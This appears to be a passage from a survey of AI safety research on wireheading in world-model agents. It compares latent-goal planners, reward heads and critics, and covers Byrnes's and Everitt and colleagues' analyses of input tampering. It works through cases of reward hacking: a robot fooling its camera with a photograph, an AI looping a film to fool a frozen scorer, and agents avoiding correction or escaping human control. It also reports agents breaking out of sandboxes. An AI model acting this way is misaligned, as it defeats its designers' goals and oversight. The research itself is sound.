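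The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. At each step, one network computes a memory vector h_t from the previous step's memory vector, latent vector and action. The encoder then combines h_t with the new image to produce the latent vector z_t. The pair (h_t, z_t) is the latent state. Because it summarizes a history, it resembles a belief state more closely than the encoding of a single frame does. Other networks use this pair to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

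The reward head's loss is

−ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t),

which is small when the head gave a high probability to the reward the agent received. The head assigns probabilities to a fixed row of possible values. If two neighboring values are 0 and 1 and the agent received 0.3, the training target puts 0.7 on the value 0 and 0.3 on the value 1. The predicted reward is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities, a very large reward does not cause a very large correction. Hafner and colleagues also set the head's output weights to zero at the start, since a randomly initialized head could predict large rewards and delay learning.

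DreamerV3 trains the reward head and the encoder together, so the rewards help shape the latent state. The other losses train the model to reconstruct the image, predict whether the episode continues and make the next latent vector predictable from the memory. The policy chooses each action without lookahead planning. It learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps in which the reward head supplies every reward. Its critic also learns from these sequences and, with a smaller weight, from recorded sequences that contain the real rewards. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a variant that trains the memory vector to predict an encoding of the next image instead of reconstructing images.

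Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, split the process into phases for Dreamer 4:

1. They train a tokenizer, an encoder that compresses video frames, by having it reconstruct partly hidden images. They freeze it and train a large transformer to predict the next frame's encoding.
2. They add a policy head and a reward head, and continue to train the transformer with them. The reward head learns to predict the current reward and those of the next eight steps.
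3. They freeze the transformer and train the policy and a value head on imagined sequences, with rewards from the reward head.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues use rewards of 0 or 1, which they derived from events logged in 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Half of the sequences in this phase accomplish one of the tasks, and the researchers do not train frame prediction on that half because doing so could make the model's imagined futures too optimistic. The transformer looks back over 9.6 seconds of play. Dreamer 4 never acts in the game during training. In tests, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%.

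*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) largely follows this recipe with a smaller model trained on 200 simulated tasks. The reward head's errors also train the prediction model, while the tokenizer stays frozen, so rewards affect how the model represents the past but not how it encodes a frame.

TD-MPC2 combines a reward head with planning. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train the encoder, the prediction model, the reward head R and a value network Q together. The losses measure errors in predicting the next latent vector, the reward and the total future reward, and the agent never reconstructs an image. Before each action it looks for the plan that maximizes

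R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1)R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H),

where γ is the discount factor and Q stands in for everything after the H planned steps. The search resembles the cross-entropy method but takes a weighted average of the samples, and a learned policy proposes some of the plans. The latent vector encodes the current observation and carries no separate memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s. The game-playing program MuZero also does without reconstruction, and trains its latent states only to predict rewards, values and moves.

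### Critics that estimate the way to a goal

Straight-line distance can be a poor guide to how far an agent still has to go. In TwoRoom, one of the tests for LeWorldModel, the agent has to pass through a door to get between rooms. Two positions on either side of the wall may look almost the same, although the route between them is long.

A goal-conditioned critic estimates the length of the route instead. Suppose the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that, and the agent needs d steps by the shortest route. The value of its state is then

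V(s, g) = γ^d.

With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away has a value of 0.90 and a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.37. An agent that moves toward higher values therefore follows the route, even where this increases its straight-line distance to the goal.

Maes and colleagues trained two such methods, GCIQL and GCIVL, as comparisons for LeWorldModel. Both learn from recorded sequences, which already contain states that can serve as goals, so the training program can work out the reward by checking whether a state equals the goal. GCIQL learns a value Q for each combination of state, action and goal by moving it toward

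r(s_t, g) + γV(s_{t+1}, g),

and leaves out the second term once the agent has arrived. A separate network learns V with an asymmetric loss. If the asymmetry parameter is 0.9, estimates that are too low cost nine times as much as estimates that are equally far too high, so V moves toward the best results in the data. GCIVL leaves out Q and learns V directly. In both methods the policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to better states than V had predicted. The critic and the policy read DINOv2 features of single images.

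Contrastive critics learn a related quantity by classification. The critic gets a state, an action and a possible goal, and has to tell goals that came later in the same sequence from goals drawn at random. With equally many of each, the best possible critic gives odds of

p(g comes later | s, a) / p(g).

If images of the cup in the drawer make up 2% of the data but 20% of the images that follow a certain action, the odds are 10 to 1. The agent can then choose the action with the highest odds for its goal, without an external reward.

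Some latent planners have replaced straight-line distance with similar measures. NGC, one of the planners Zhang and colleagues list, measures distance to the goal on a graph of neighboring latent states. Its published success rates are 99.4% for a reaching task and 57.9% for moving a cube. LeWorldModel scored 86.3% and 65.0% in Zhang and colleagues' own runs, so the change does not help everywhere.

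### The families side by side

In the table, "frozen" means that the encoder does not change while the agent learns its behavior or plans, even if it changed earlier. "None" in the last column means that no outside process sends the agent a reward, though a person may still supply a goal image or a demonstration.

| Family | System | What it computes, and when | What the latent state covers | Encoder | What trains the encoder | Outside reward |
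|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | RIG | Closeness to a sampled goal vector, during policy training | One frame | Keeps learning | Image reconstruction, with a penalty toward a normal distribution | None |
| Distance reward | GORDON | Negative distance to the average goal vector plus a bonus, during policy training | One frame, and which objects have moved | Frozen | Alignment of demonstrations, reconstruction of objects | None |
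| Latent planner | DINO-WM | Squared distance from predicted end to goal, before acting | One frame; the predictor sees up to three | Frozen | Pretraining on images | None |
| Latent planner | V-JEPA 2-AC | Absolute distance from predicted end to goal, before acting | One frame; the predictor can also use earlier frames and the arm's position | Frozen | Prediction of hidden parts of videos | None |
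| Latent planner | LeWorldModel | Squared distance from predicted end to goal, before acting | One frame; the predictor sees up to three | Frozen | Prediction of the next encoding, with a penalty toward a normal distribution | None |
| Reward head | DreamerV3 | Predicted rewards in imagined sequences, during policy training | History | Keeps learning | Reconstruction, latent prediction, reward and episode continuation | Yes, during training |
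| Reward head | Dreamer 4 | Predicted rewards in imagined sequences, during policy training | History of 9.6 seconds | Frozen | Reconstruction for the tokenizer; prediction of frames, actions and rewards for the transformer | Yes, as labels on recorded data |
| Reward head | TD-MPC2 | Predicted rewards plus a final value, before acting | Current observation | Keeps learning | Prediction of the next encoding, reward and value | Yes, during training |
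| Critic | GCIQL and GCIVL | Value of a state for a given goal, during policy training | One frame | Frozen | Pretraining on images | None |

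## The case that latent-goal agents have model-based utilities, and the case that they do not

A latent-goal reward scores latent states rather than camera images, so it looks like one of Hibbard's model-based utilities. If it is one, then by Hibbard's argument the agent should gain nothing by fooling its sensors. But the score may only test what the camera shows, in which case the agent has the same reason to use a delusion box as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

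### The resemblance to Hibbard's design

Unlike Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, a latent planner such as LeWorldModel receives no reward that a delusion box could overwrite. The forum essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* makes the same contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the designers build the standard for success into the agent instead of having a human supervisor tell it how well it is doing.

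The agent also evaluates predicted states with its current function, like the chess program that does not reset its utility. If the cup robot evaluated a plan to replace its distance function with one that always returns 0, its current function would score that plan poorly, because the plan leaves the cup on the counter.

A model that predicts in latent space can also leave out details it can't predict. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compares a good representation to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts pressure while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. He gives an everyday example in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction or what every pixel of the next video frame will be. A score computed in a latent space that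 omits such details should depend on things like "the pen fell" or "the cup is in the drawer", and much less on the pixels.

Latent goals seem to fill a gap in Hibbard's proposal, which left open how an agent would match a picture to its model. The encoder does the matching by turning the goal picture into a vector in the same space as the agent's own states, so the designers don't have to find out which part of the vector represents the cup.

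### LeCun's objective-driven agent

The most ambitious design of this kind is LeCun's own. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs the company AMI Labs. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep a number called the energy, or cost, as low as possible. Like LeWorldModel, it can plan by searching for actions with a low predicted cost. But where LeWorldModel scores only the last predicted state, LeCun's agent scores every one and adds up the scores,

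F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]),

where s[t] is the latent state that the world model predicts after t steps.

The cost has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The *intrinsic cost* IC is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms,

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s).

LeCun's examples for a robot include overloads, dangerous heat and low battery reserves, along with social terms such as finding human pain unpleasant. TC is a critic network that learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost from the current state. LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent's behavior could collapse or drift. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds that the intrinsic cost covers violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints.

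Because the agent scores every predicted state, such guardrail terms can change the route it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup robot can take a direct route with predicted distances to the goal of 3, 2 and 0.4 after each movement, or a detour with distances of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0.4. The direct route brings the arm close to a person, so a guardrail term adds 10. The totals are 15.4 for the direct route and 12.4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. But if the only detour took eight movements with an average distance of 2.5, its total would be 20 and the robot would take the direct route. When the terms are added like this, the agent will still choose a plan that violates a guardrail if every other plan has a higher total.

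The "immutable" cost is also partly adjustable. Its terms are fixed, but a module called the *configurator* sets their weights, u₁ to u_k, for each task. LeCun recommends keeping these adjustments simple, because complex ones might make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. The agent also has a fast mode, in which a policy network trained to imitate the planner's choices acts without using the world model or the cost. Checking predicted states before acting therefore covers only planned actions.

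In 2026 LeCun presented safety as something the architecture should supply. He said in Seoul on October 12 that users can talk language models out of their safety rules with suitable prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain them, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Future objective-driven systems, by contrast, could evaluate safety constraints before carrying out an action. He conceded that this is not simple, but called it a problem that engineering can solve. A Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* draws the same contrast between systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and systems that rely on fine-tuning for safety.

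LeCun does not rely on the architecture alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". That point about containment would hold for any kind of agent. The claim that matters for wireheading is the one made in Seoul, which is a forecast. An agent can check a constraint before acting only if its predicted state shows whether the action would violate the constraint.

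The forum essay on LeCun's design argues that the agent's explicit planning has a practical advantage even if the cost function is wrong, because people could inspect the predicted states and stop a plan that contains a catastrophe. This would require people to understand the world model's hidden states, which the essay considers doable. One commenter replied that those states are still "a big old pile of vectors".

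### A goal picture makes the reward a function of images

For a latent-goal reward with a single-frame encoder, the case against takes one line of algebra. Write the reward at time t as

r_t = −‖enc(o_t) − enc(o_g)‖.

Because the designers have chosen the goal image o_g and the encoder's weights are frozen, the reward depends only on the current image o_t and can be written as f(o_t). This is an observation-based utility, even though the agent computes it through a latent vector. The sparse version, which is 1 or 0, is the kind of test g that Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent applies to its observations.

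Planning on predicted states doesn't change this. LeWorldModel's predictor learns to output the encoding of the next camera image, so ẑ_T estimates enc(o_T). When the planner minimizes ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², it searches for actions that lead to a camera image whose encoding is close to that of the goal image. Putting the cup in the drawer is one way to get such an image.

How strongly the agent prefers a shortcut depends on how it discounts time. Ring and Orseau's threshold of 2^(n−m), for a shortcut of n steps and an honest route of m steps, holds for an agent that halves the value with every step of delay. For a critic that learns values of the form γ^d, a shortcut that works with probability p is worth pγⁿ and the honest route γᵐ, so the agent takes the shortcut when

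p > γ^(m−n).

If the photograph is three steps away and the drawer is ten steps away, the robot prefers the trick when p exceeds 0.008 for γ = 0.5, or 0.93 for γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore needs much more confidence in the trick, but it still prefers the trick once it is confident enough. These thresholds assume that a failed attempt is worth nothing. They are lower if the robot can put the photograph down and go back to moving the cup.

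Abstraction can also make the agent easier to fool. An encoder that discards unpredictable detail may discard the glare and grain of a sheet of paper and the slight shake of the gripper holding it. Those details distinguish a photograph of the kitchen from the kitchen itself. The better the encoder recognizes "a cup in a drawer" under any lighting, the more readily it may recognize one in a photograph.

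This reduction to sensor data is not a decisive objection, though, because Hibbard's own u(h) is also a function of the agent's history of observations and actions, as is any utility that an agent can compute from what it has received and done. A reward fails to prevent wireheading if it gives a high score to histories in which the agent has tampered. A function of the current image alone will do this whenever the tampering produces the right image. A function of the whole history at least has the information it would need to avoid it.

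### The cup, the photograph and the dropped cup

The cup robot illustrates the difference, using invented distances and probabilities. The cup starts on the counter. The designers have encoded a picture of it in the open drawer as the goal. The robot can try to move the cup to the drawer, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the cup on the floor. It can instead hold a print of the goal picture up to the camera lens, which works 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the camera looking at the counter.

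| Outcome | Where the cup is | Distance to the goal, single-frame encoder | Distance to the goal, history-based belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts the cup in the drawer | Drawer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The robot drops the cup | Floor | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The robot holds up the photograph | Counter | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| The photograph slips out of view | Counter | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the single-frame encoder, the photograph comes closer to the goal than the real drawer does, because the print reproduces the lighting of the goal picture and the kitchen today does not. The expected distances are

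moving the cup: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 0.96

holding up the photograph: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5.0 = 0.44

so the robot holds up the photograph. The print doesn't even have to be good. A blurred one at a distance of 0.7 would give an expected distance of about 0.92 and still win narrowly, because the robot is less likely to fumble a sheet of paper than a cup.

A robot with a history-based belief state remembers that the cup was on the counter, that it never picked the cup up, and that it just moved a sheet of paper in front of the lens. If its model of these events is right, the image of a drawer doesn't change its belief about where the cup is. The distance stays at 5.0 whether or not the photograph slips, and moving the cup is the best option by a wide margin, with 0.96.

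The belief state has to be right about the photograph for this to work. Let w be the probability that the robot, after holding up the print, assigns to the cup being in the drawer, and weight the distances by it as Hibbard's formula does. The expected distance for the photograph is then

0.95 × (0.4w + 5.0(1 − w)) + 0.05 × 5.0 = 5.0 − 4.37w,

which falls below 0.96 when w is greater than about 0.92. That would be a strange thing to believe about a photograph one has just put there oneself. But a learned belief state gets its trust in new images from its training data, and if no image in those data was ever misleading, the network may well let the image override its memory. The robot would then be back in much the same position as with the single-frame encoder.

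DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel all compare encodings of single frames at the goal, so the single-frame distances apply to them. Their world models may not predict what a photograph in front of the lens would look like, in which case their planners would not find the trick. That protection lasts only until the models can make this prediction, and designers usually want better models. The remedy in Hibbard's argument is different because his agent correctly predicts the effect of the photograph and still has no reason to use it.

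A guardrail cost depends on the encoder in the same way. If the robot covers its lens with a picture of an empty kitchen, a state encoded from a single frame contains no person, so a term that penalizes coming close to people adds nothing to the total cost.

### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

Byrnes (2023) raises a similar objection to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost module, and that LeCun's few sentences about it suggest a bad approach. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and agrees with LeCun about much of what such systems will look like.

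Some of LeCun's suggested terms, Byrnes argues, give the agent reasons to escape control. If low battery charge is costly and people might decline to recharge the robot, then the robot benefits from making sure that it doesn't need their permission. The social terms are supposed to pull the other way, so Byrnes tries to work out how someone might build them:

- People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy or are in pain.
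- A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings.
- The designers freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes suggests that an AI with this cost might notice that films of happy people score well and begin to make its own. While adjusting the settings, it might find a texture that makes the frozen network give absurdly high scores, and then play that film in a loop. This is input tampering, like the cup robot's use of the photograph. Freezing the network doesn't prevent this, because the flaw is in the frozen function itself. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI straps people into beds on heroin drips until they praise it. The cameras record accurately in this case, so it is reward hacking without input tampering.

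Byrnes finds a second weak point in the critic, which has to estimate the intrinsic cost of situations unlike any in its past. An agent that searches a very wide range of plans will tend to find the ones whose cost the critic underestimates and mistake them for clever ideas. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that look unfamiliar, but expects the obvious versions to severely limit the agent's ability to learn and do research.

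A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design reads the latent state, not raw sensor data. Defenders of latent-goal rewards make the same argument. Byrnes granted that this might reduce the first problem but saw no reason for it to disappear. Using the latent state could also make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to label vectors that partly reflect how the AI is thinking about a scene. For example, a person may feel physically well but be in distress, and the right label would depend on which of these the vector represents.

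Byrnes then asked how an immutable cost could work if self-supervised learning keeps changing the latent variables it takes as input. In the earlier two-number example, the goal picture had the encoding (4, 6). If further training made the encoder output (6, 4) for the same picture, a cost hard-wired to (4, 6) would give a distance of about 2.8 even when the cup is already in the drawer. Designers can re-encode the goal picture after every update, but a learned scoring network like the one Byrnes describes would need retraining, so it would no longer be immutable.

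### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov answered in the comments that immutability is a matter of degree. A module that never learns while the agent runs still changes whenever engineers release a new version, so it can be seen as learning very slowly. The same can apply to the world model. If its higher levels change slowly enough, the critic, the tools for interpreting the latent states and people's understanding of the system can all keep up. Leventov thought these levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time, since people need about that long to get used to a new kind of mind. Leventov also suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into human-readable text.

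Slowing the model's updates answers Byrnes's question, because a cost can then keep using the latents it was designed for. But it also makes the model's errors last longer. If a robot's frozen model was trained without examples of a photograph covering a lens, the robot would keep its mistaken beliefs about photographs until the next version.

A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023), proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, LeCun's hierarchical world model that predicts in latent space at several levels of abstraction. The controller would keep statistics on how much of a plan's score usually comes from social terms and how much from terms such as power and resources. The second kind would normally dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife. If they dominated the robot's plan for a whole day among people,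 the controller would interrupt and make the agent plan again.

The controller would compare the sources of a plan's score, so it would not detect a plan that scores well on the social terms by triggering them falsely. Byrnes's film of happy people is an example. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it, and added that once the robot can tamper with itself "all bets are off", because it could change even the "immutable" intrinsic cost. Leventov considered that problem unsolved but outside Byrnes's main topic.

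Leventov conceded more than necessary on this point, because a planner that foresees the consequences of rewriting its cost function has no incentive to do so. It can still have an incentive to falsify its inputs, since the photograph scores well under a single-frame encoder.

### The factual questions

Neither side disputes that the reward comes from a latent vector, or that this vector comes from sensor readings. They part over facts about particular agents, and Everitt and colleagues' conditions for belief-based rewards turn on several of the same facts:

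- Does the vector that the agent scores carry a record of earlier images and of the agent's own actions, or does it describe only the current frame?
- After training on sensor data, does the world model predict that covering the lens leaves the cup where it was? A model that has only ever seen honest images could fit its data perfectly and get this wrong.
- Does the distance to the goal follow the cup, or whatever usually looks like the cup in a drawer? The answer depends on which details the encoder has learned to discard.
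- Does a given latent vector still mean the same thing when the agent uses it as when the designers set the goal?
- Does the agent choose by scoring predicted futures with its present function, or did training reinforce whatever had produced a high score in the past? LeCun's planner does the former. An agent trained on a latent distance as its reward has been through the latter, and may have learned to use the photograph without ever evaluating a plan.
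- How hard does the planner search? Byrnes's concern about the critic applies to any learned score, and a search through thousands of plans has many chances to find one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

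## The conditions under which belief-based rewards remove the incentive to tamper

Hibbard's argument works for some ways of representing and scoring a situation and fails for others, so both sides of the dispute over latent-goal agents can be partly right. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs has no reason to fool its sensors if six conditions hold. They state five of these, and the sixth follows from the kind of agent they define.

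### Fake diamonds on the lens

Their model of input tampering splits the environment into two parts. S_t holds the facts that matter for the task at time t, such as where the diamonds are. Θ_t describes how those facts turn into an observation, for example whether there is tape on the lens:

o_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

The agent's actions can change both parts. Input tampering means pushing Θ_t outside its intended range.

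In their grid world, the agent moves objects by walking into them. To complete the task, it steps up, then steps right and pushes the only diamond into the goal area. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the agent's most recent view of that area. Two special tiles change what the agent sees. Each visit to the first covers one of the four tiles in its view with a picture of a diamond, and each visit to the second does the same with a picture of a rock. The pictures travel with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

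Pushing the diamond in and stopping earns a reward of 1 per step from the second step on, or T − 1 in an episode of T steps. Four taped diamonds can earn 4 per step, but the agent first has to collect them and walk to the goal area. If these rewards start at step 15 (an invented figure), they total 4(T − 14), which is more than T − 1 in any episode longer than 18 steps.

### Why a standard agent may tamper

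Everitt and colleagues study such incentives with causal influence diagrams. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines one as a causal Bayesian network (a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects) with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for the quantities that score it. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and if this raises its reward. Two rules let a reader check a diagram for such goals:

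- The agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward.
- If every path from that thing to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

In the grid world, the agent can affect its reward along two paths:

action → position of the diamond → image → reward

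action → lens → image → reward

Because the second path exists, Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function (Claim 6). They say "may" because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

Taping on the diamonds isn't worthwhile in a short episode. If the agent shares its camera with the reward function, it loses information by covering the lens, so it has some reason to keep the lens clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses nothing by covering it, and the incentive to tamper is stronger. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering always wins covers only the case where one action earns the maximum reward immediately from any state. It doesn't cover the grid world, where taping on the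 diamonds takes several moves.

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function. Extending this approach to observations would mean scoring future states as the agent's present sensors would show them, which is hard to do. In an earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues explain that designers can easily give the agent the reward program to use in planning, but they don't control how the world relates to the agent's observations.

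### Scoring the whole history

Another remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of observations and actions. Claim 7 is that such a reward function can avoid the tampering problem whenever some deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action after the same history, reliably does the task. Since the history records every action, the function can be designed to reward the agent only as long as its actions have all matched that policy's. In the grid world, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and stops.

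This reward function isn't useful in practice, because designers who could write it could usually program the policy directly. They need a function that rewards the finished task and leaves the agent to work out how to complete it. But Claim 7 confirms that a reward can depend only on sensor readings and actions without giving the agent a reason to tamper. The method doesn't protect the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced it, the original no longer determines whether the agent gets a reward.

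### Scoring beliefs

An agent that plans with a model already has a compact version of its history. This is its belief state b_t, which contains what the agent needs to predict its observations:

P(future observations | history, policy) = P(future observations | b_t, policy)

Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's proposal as a reward computed from the agent's beliefs, r_t = R(b_t). Observations then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

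The restated proposal is less demanding than Hibbard's original, in which the agent has to find a program that explains its history. A belief state can be any summary that supports the predictions, including the internal state of a recurrent neural network. DreamerV3's latent state could therefore serve as a belief state, but the encoding of a single frame could do so only if that frame contains everything the agent needs.

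But the reward now depends on how the model encodes beliefs. If the encoding changed, through training or tampering, the same reward function could pay for the opposite outcome. How an agent deals with this depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent, using TI to stand for time inconsistency:

- A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its later self will act on the changed model. Claim 8 is that it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, because of the path from its action now, through the later model, the later action and the resulting belief, to the reward.
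- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. This removes the path from the later model to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9).

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Suppose engineers update the cup robot's model every night at its charging dock. A TI-considering robot may have a reason to stay away from the dock, unless the engineers adjust the reward function to match each update. A TI-ignoring robot has no reason to avoid the dock, but it also has no reason to protect its model from accidental damage.

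Claim 9 is about the model, not the lens. The agent can still affect its reward along the path

action → lens → image → belief → reward,

so the diagram doesn't rule out input tampering. In the earlier version of the paper, the reward depended directly on the states that the agent believes in. The lens then affected the reward only through the agent's later actions, and Everitt and colleagues claimed outright that such agents have no incentive to tamper with their observations. In the final version, the reward is a function of the belief state, and they say that this solves input tampering only if the function can accurately infer from that state whether the task is complete.

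### The six conditions

| Condition | What has to be true | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by evaluation | The agent chooses by predicting the beliefs that each plan leads to and scoring them with its current reward function | Not stated, but follows from the definition of the agent |
| Fixed reward function | The function from beliefs to rewards does not change | Claims 8 and 9 |
| Private model | The model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions | Claims 8 and 9 |
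| Informative observations | Observations sometimes reveal progress on the task | Text after Claim 9 |
| Task-bearing beliefs | The belief state represents that progress | Text after Claim 9 |
| Correct reading | The reward function infers correctly from the belief state whether the task is done | Text after Claim 9 |

*Choice by evaluation* prevents a kind of cheating that the other conditions allow. Suppose the cup robot could write "the cup is in the drawer" into tomorrow's memory. According to its present beliefs, the cup would still be on the counter, so the plan would score badly. A robot that scored plans by what it would believe tomorrow would choose to rewrite its memory. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which lets people believe that the world is perfect. They note that all their agents plan with a model, and that the question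 may be subtler for agents that don't.

The *fixed reward function* matters because the agent might otherwise change the function or prevent people from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the grid world, where the reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A TI-considering agent that scores plans with its present function avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended. Designers can combine belief-based rewards with this way of planning, so occasional changes to the reward function don't necessarily make the approach fail.

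The *private model* condition fails if anyone acts on the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose engineers watch a display of the cup robot's belief state and recharge its battery whenever the display shows the cup in the drawer. The belief itself now affects the world, so the robot may gain by altering the model that produces it. Inspecting an agent's predicted states to stop bad plans, as the defenders of LeCun's design suggest, breaks the condition in the same way. Strictly speaking, no physical agent satisfies it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world is made of the same kind of parts as everything else and has no well-defined input and output channels. In practice, the violation matters only if the model's effects on the world are large enough to influence the agent's choice of plan.

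Informative observations are necessary because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes. If the task were to put a clean cup in the drawer and the camera couldn't show dirt, the robot's beliefs would not track whether it had succeeded.

*Task-bearing beliefs* require more than this, because the history may contain a fact that the belief state leaves out. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible future observation depends on it. In the grid world, the taped pictures come off when the agent tries to add a fifth, revealing the real diamonds, so a good predictor has to remember where they are while the lens is covered. If the tape were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could forget the diamonds without predicting any worse.

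The first condition Everitt and colleagues give is that the reward function must interpret the agent's belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering those states. They see some reason for optimism because the agent doesn't tamper with its model. This keeps the relation between states of the world and belief states stable, so the belief states can be interpreted, at least in principle.

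Even a reward function that correctly identifies which number in the belief state is the probability of success can use that number incorrectly. Suppose the drawer is shut, the robot is 90% sure that the cup is inside, and there is no time left to move anything. If the robot opens the drawer to check, its belief will rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0 with probability 0.1.

| Reward function | Average reward if it doesn't check | Average reward if it checks |
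|---|---|---|
| Equal to the belief | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 if the belief is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 if the belief is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only once it is clear that the task is complete, hoping this will give the agent a reason to find out. The 0.95 threshold has that effect on the robot. With the 0.8 threshold, the robot does better not to look, and it would have a reason to cover its own lens if the inside of the drawer were about to come into view. It would then be interfering with its sensor to protect its reward, even though its model is correct and it is not deceiving itself.

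Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis in ways that matter for latent-goal agents. They model agents that learn while acting in the environment, and expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that learn from recorded data, as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel do. They do not cover objectives that an agent generates for itself, such as RIG's imagined goals. They also leave for later work the tasks of turning the design principles into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible.

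### Demski's easy and hard problems

Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, distinguishes two wireheading problems that correspond roughly to choice by evaluation and correct reading. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) describes "the easy problem," in which agents that predict their reward and try to maximize it have a reason to hack whatever supplies it. Choice by evaluation solves this problem, as with the chess program that does not reset its utility. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a capable agent works against one defense after another, but that the problem vanishes once the agent evaluates plans in this way.

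The hard problem is specifying what the agent should want when nobody can write it down as a function. If the goal is to satisfy people, for example, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug. Evaluating plans with the current utility function doesn't prevent this, because the plan would score well under that function.

Demski finds a similar difficulty with goals about the physical world. If designers train a network on camera images to recognize bridge-building, an agent that uses the network to score its plans has a reason to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add such tricks to the training data as negative examples, but they can't anticipate them all.

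Demski's next proposal is close to a belief-based reward. The agent learns a world model without any goal, and a separate classifier learns to recognize bridge-building from the states of that model. The agent should reject even a trick nobody has thought of, because its model predicts that no bridge will result. If the model changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, which also deals with the ontological crises de Blanc described.

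This classifier can still learn the wrong thing. People label the training examples, so the rule "situations that people labeled as bridge-building for this system" always fits the labels at least as well as the rule "bridge-building". More negative examples can't separate the two rules, because that would take an example of bridge-building that people had labeled as something else. Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up examples instead, including imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. This would require explaining the contents of the learned model in terms that people can understand.

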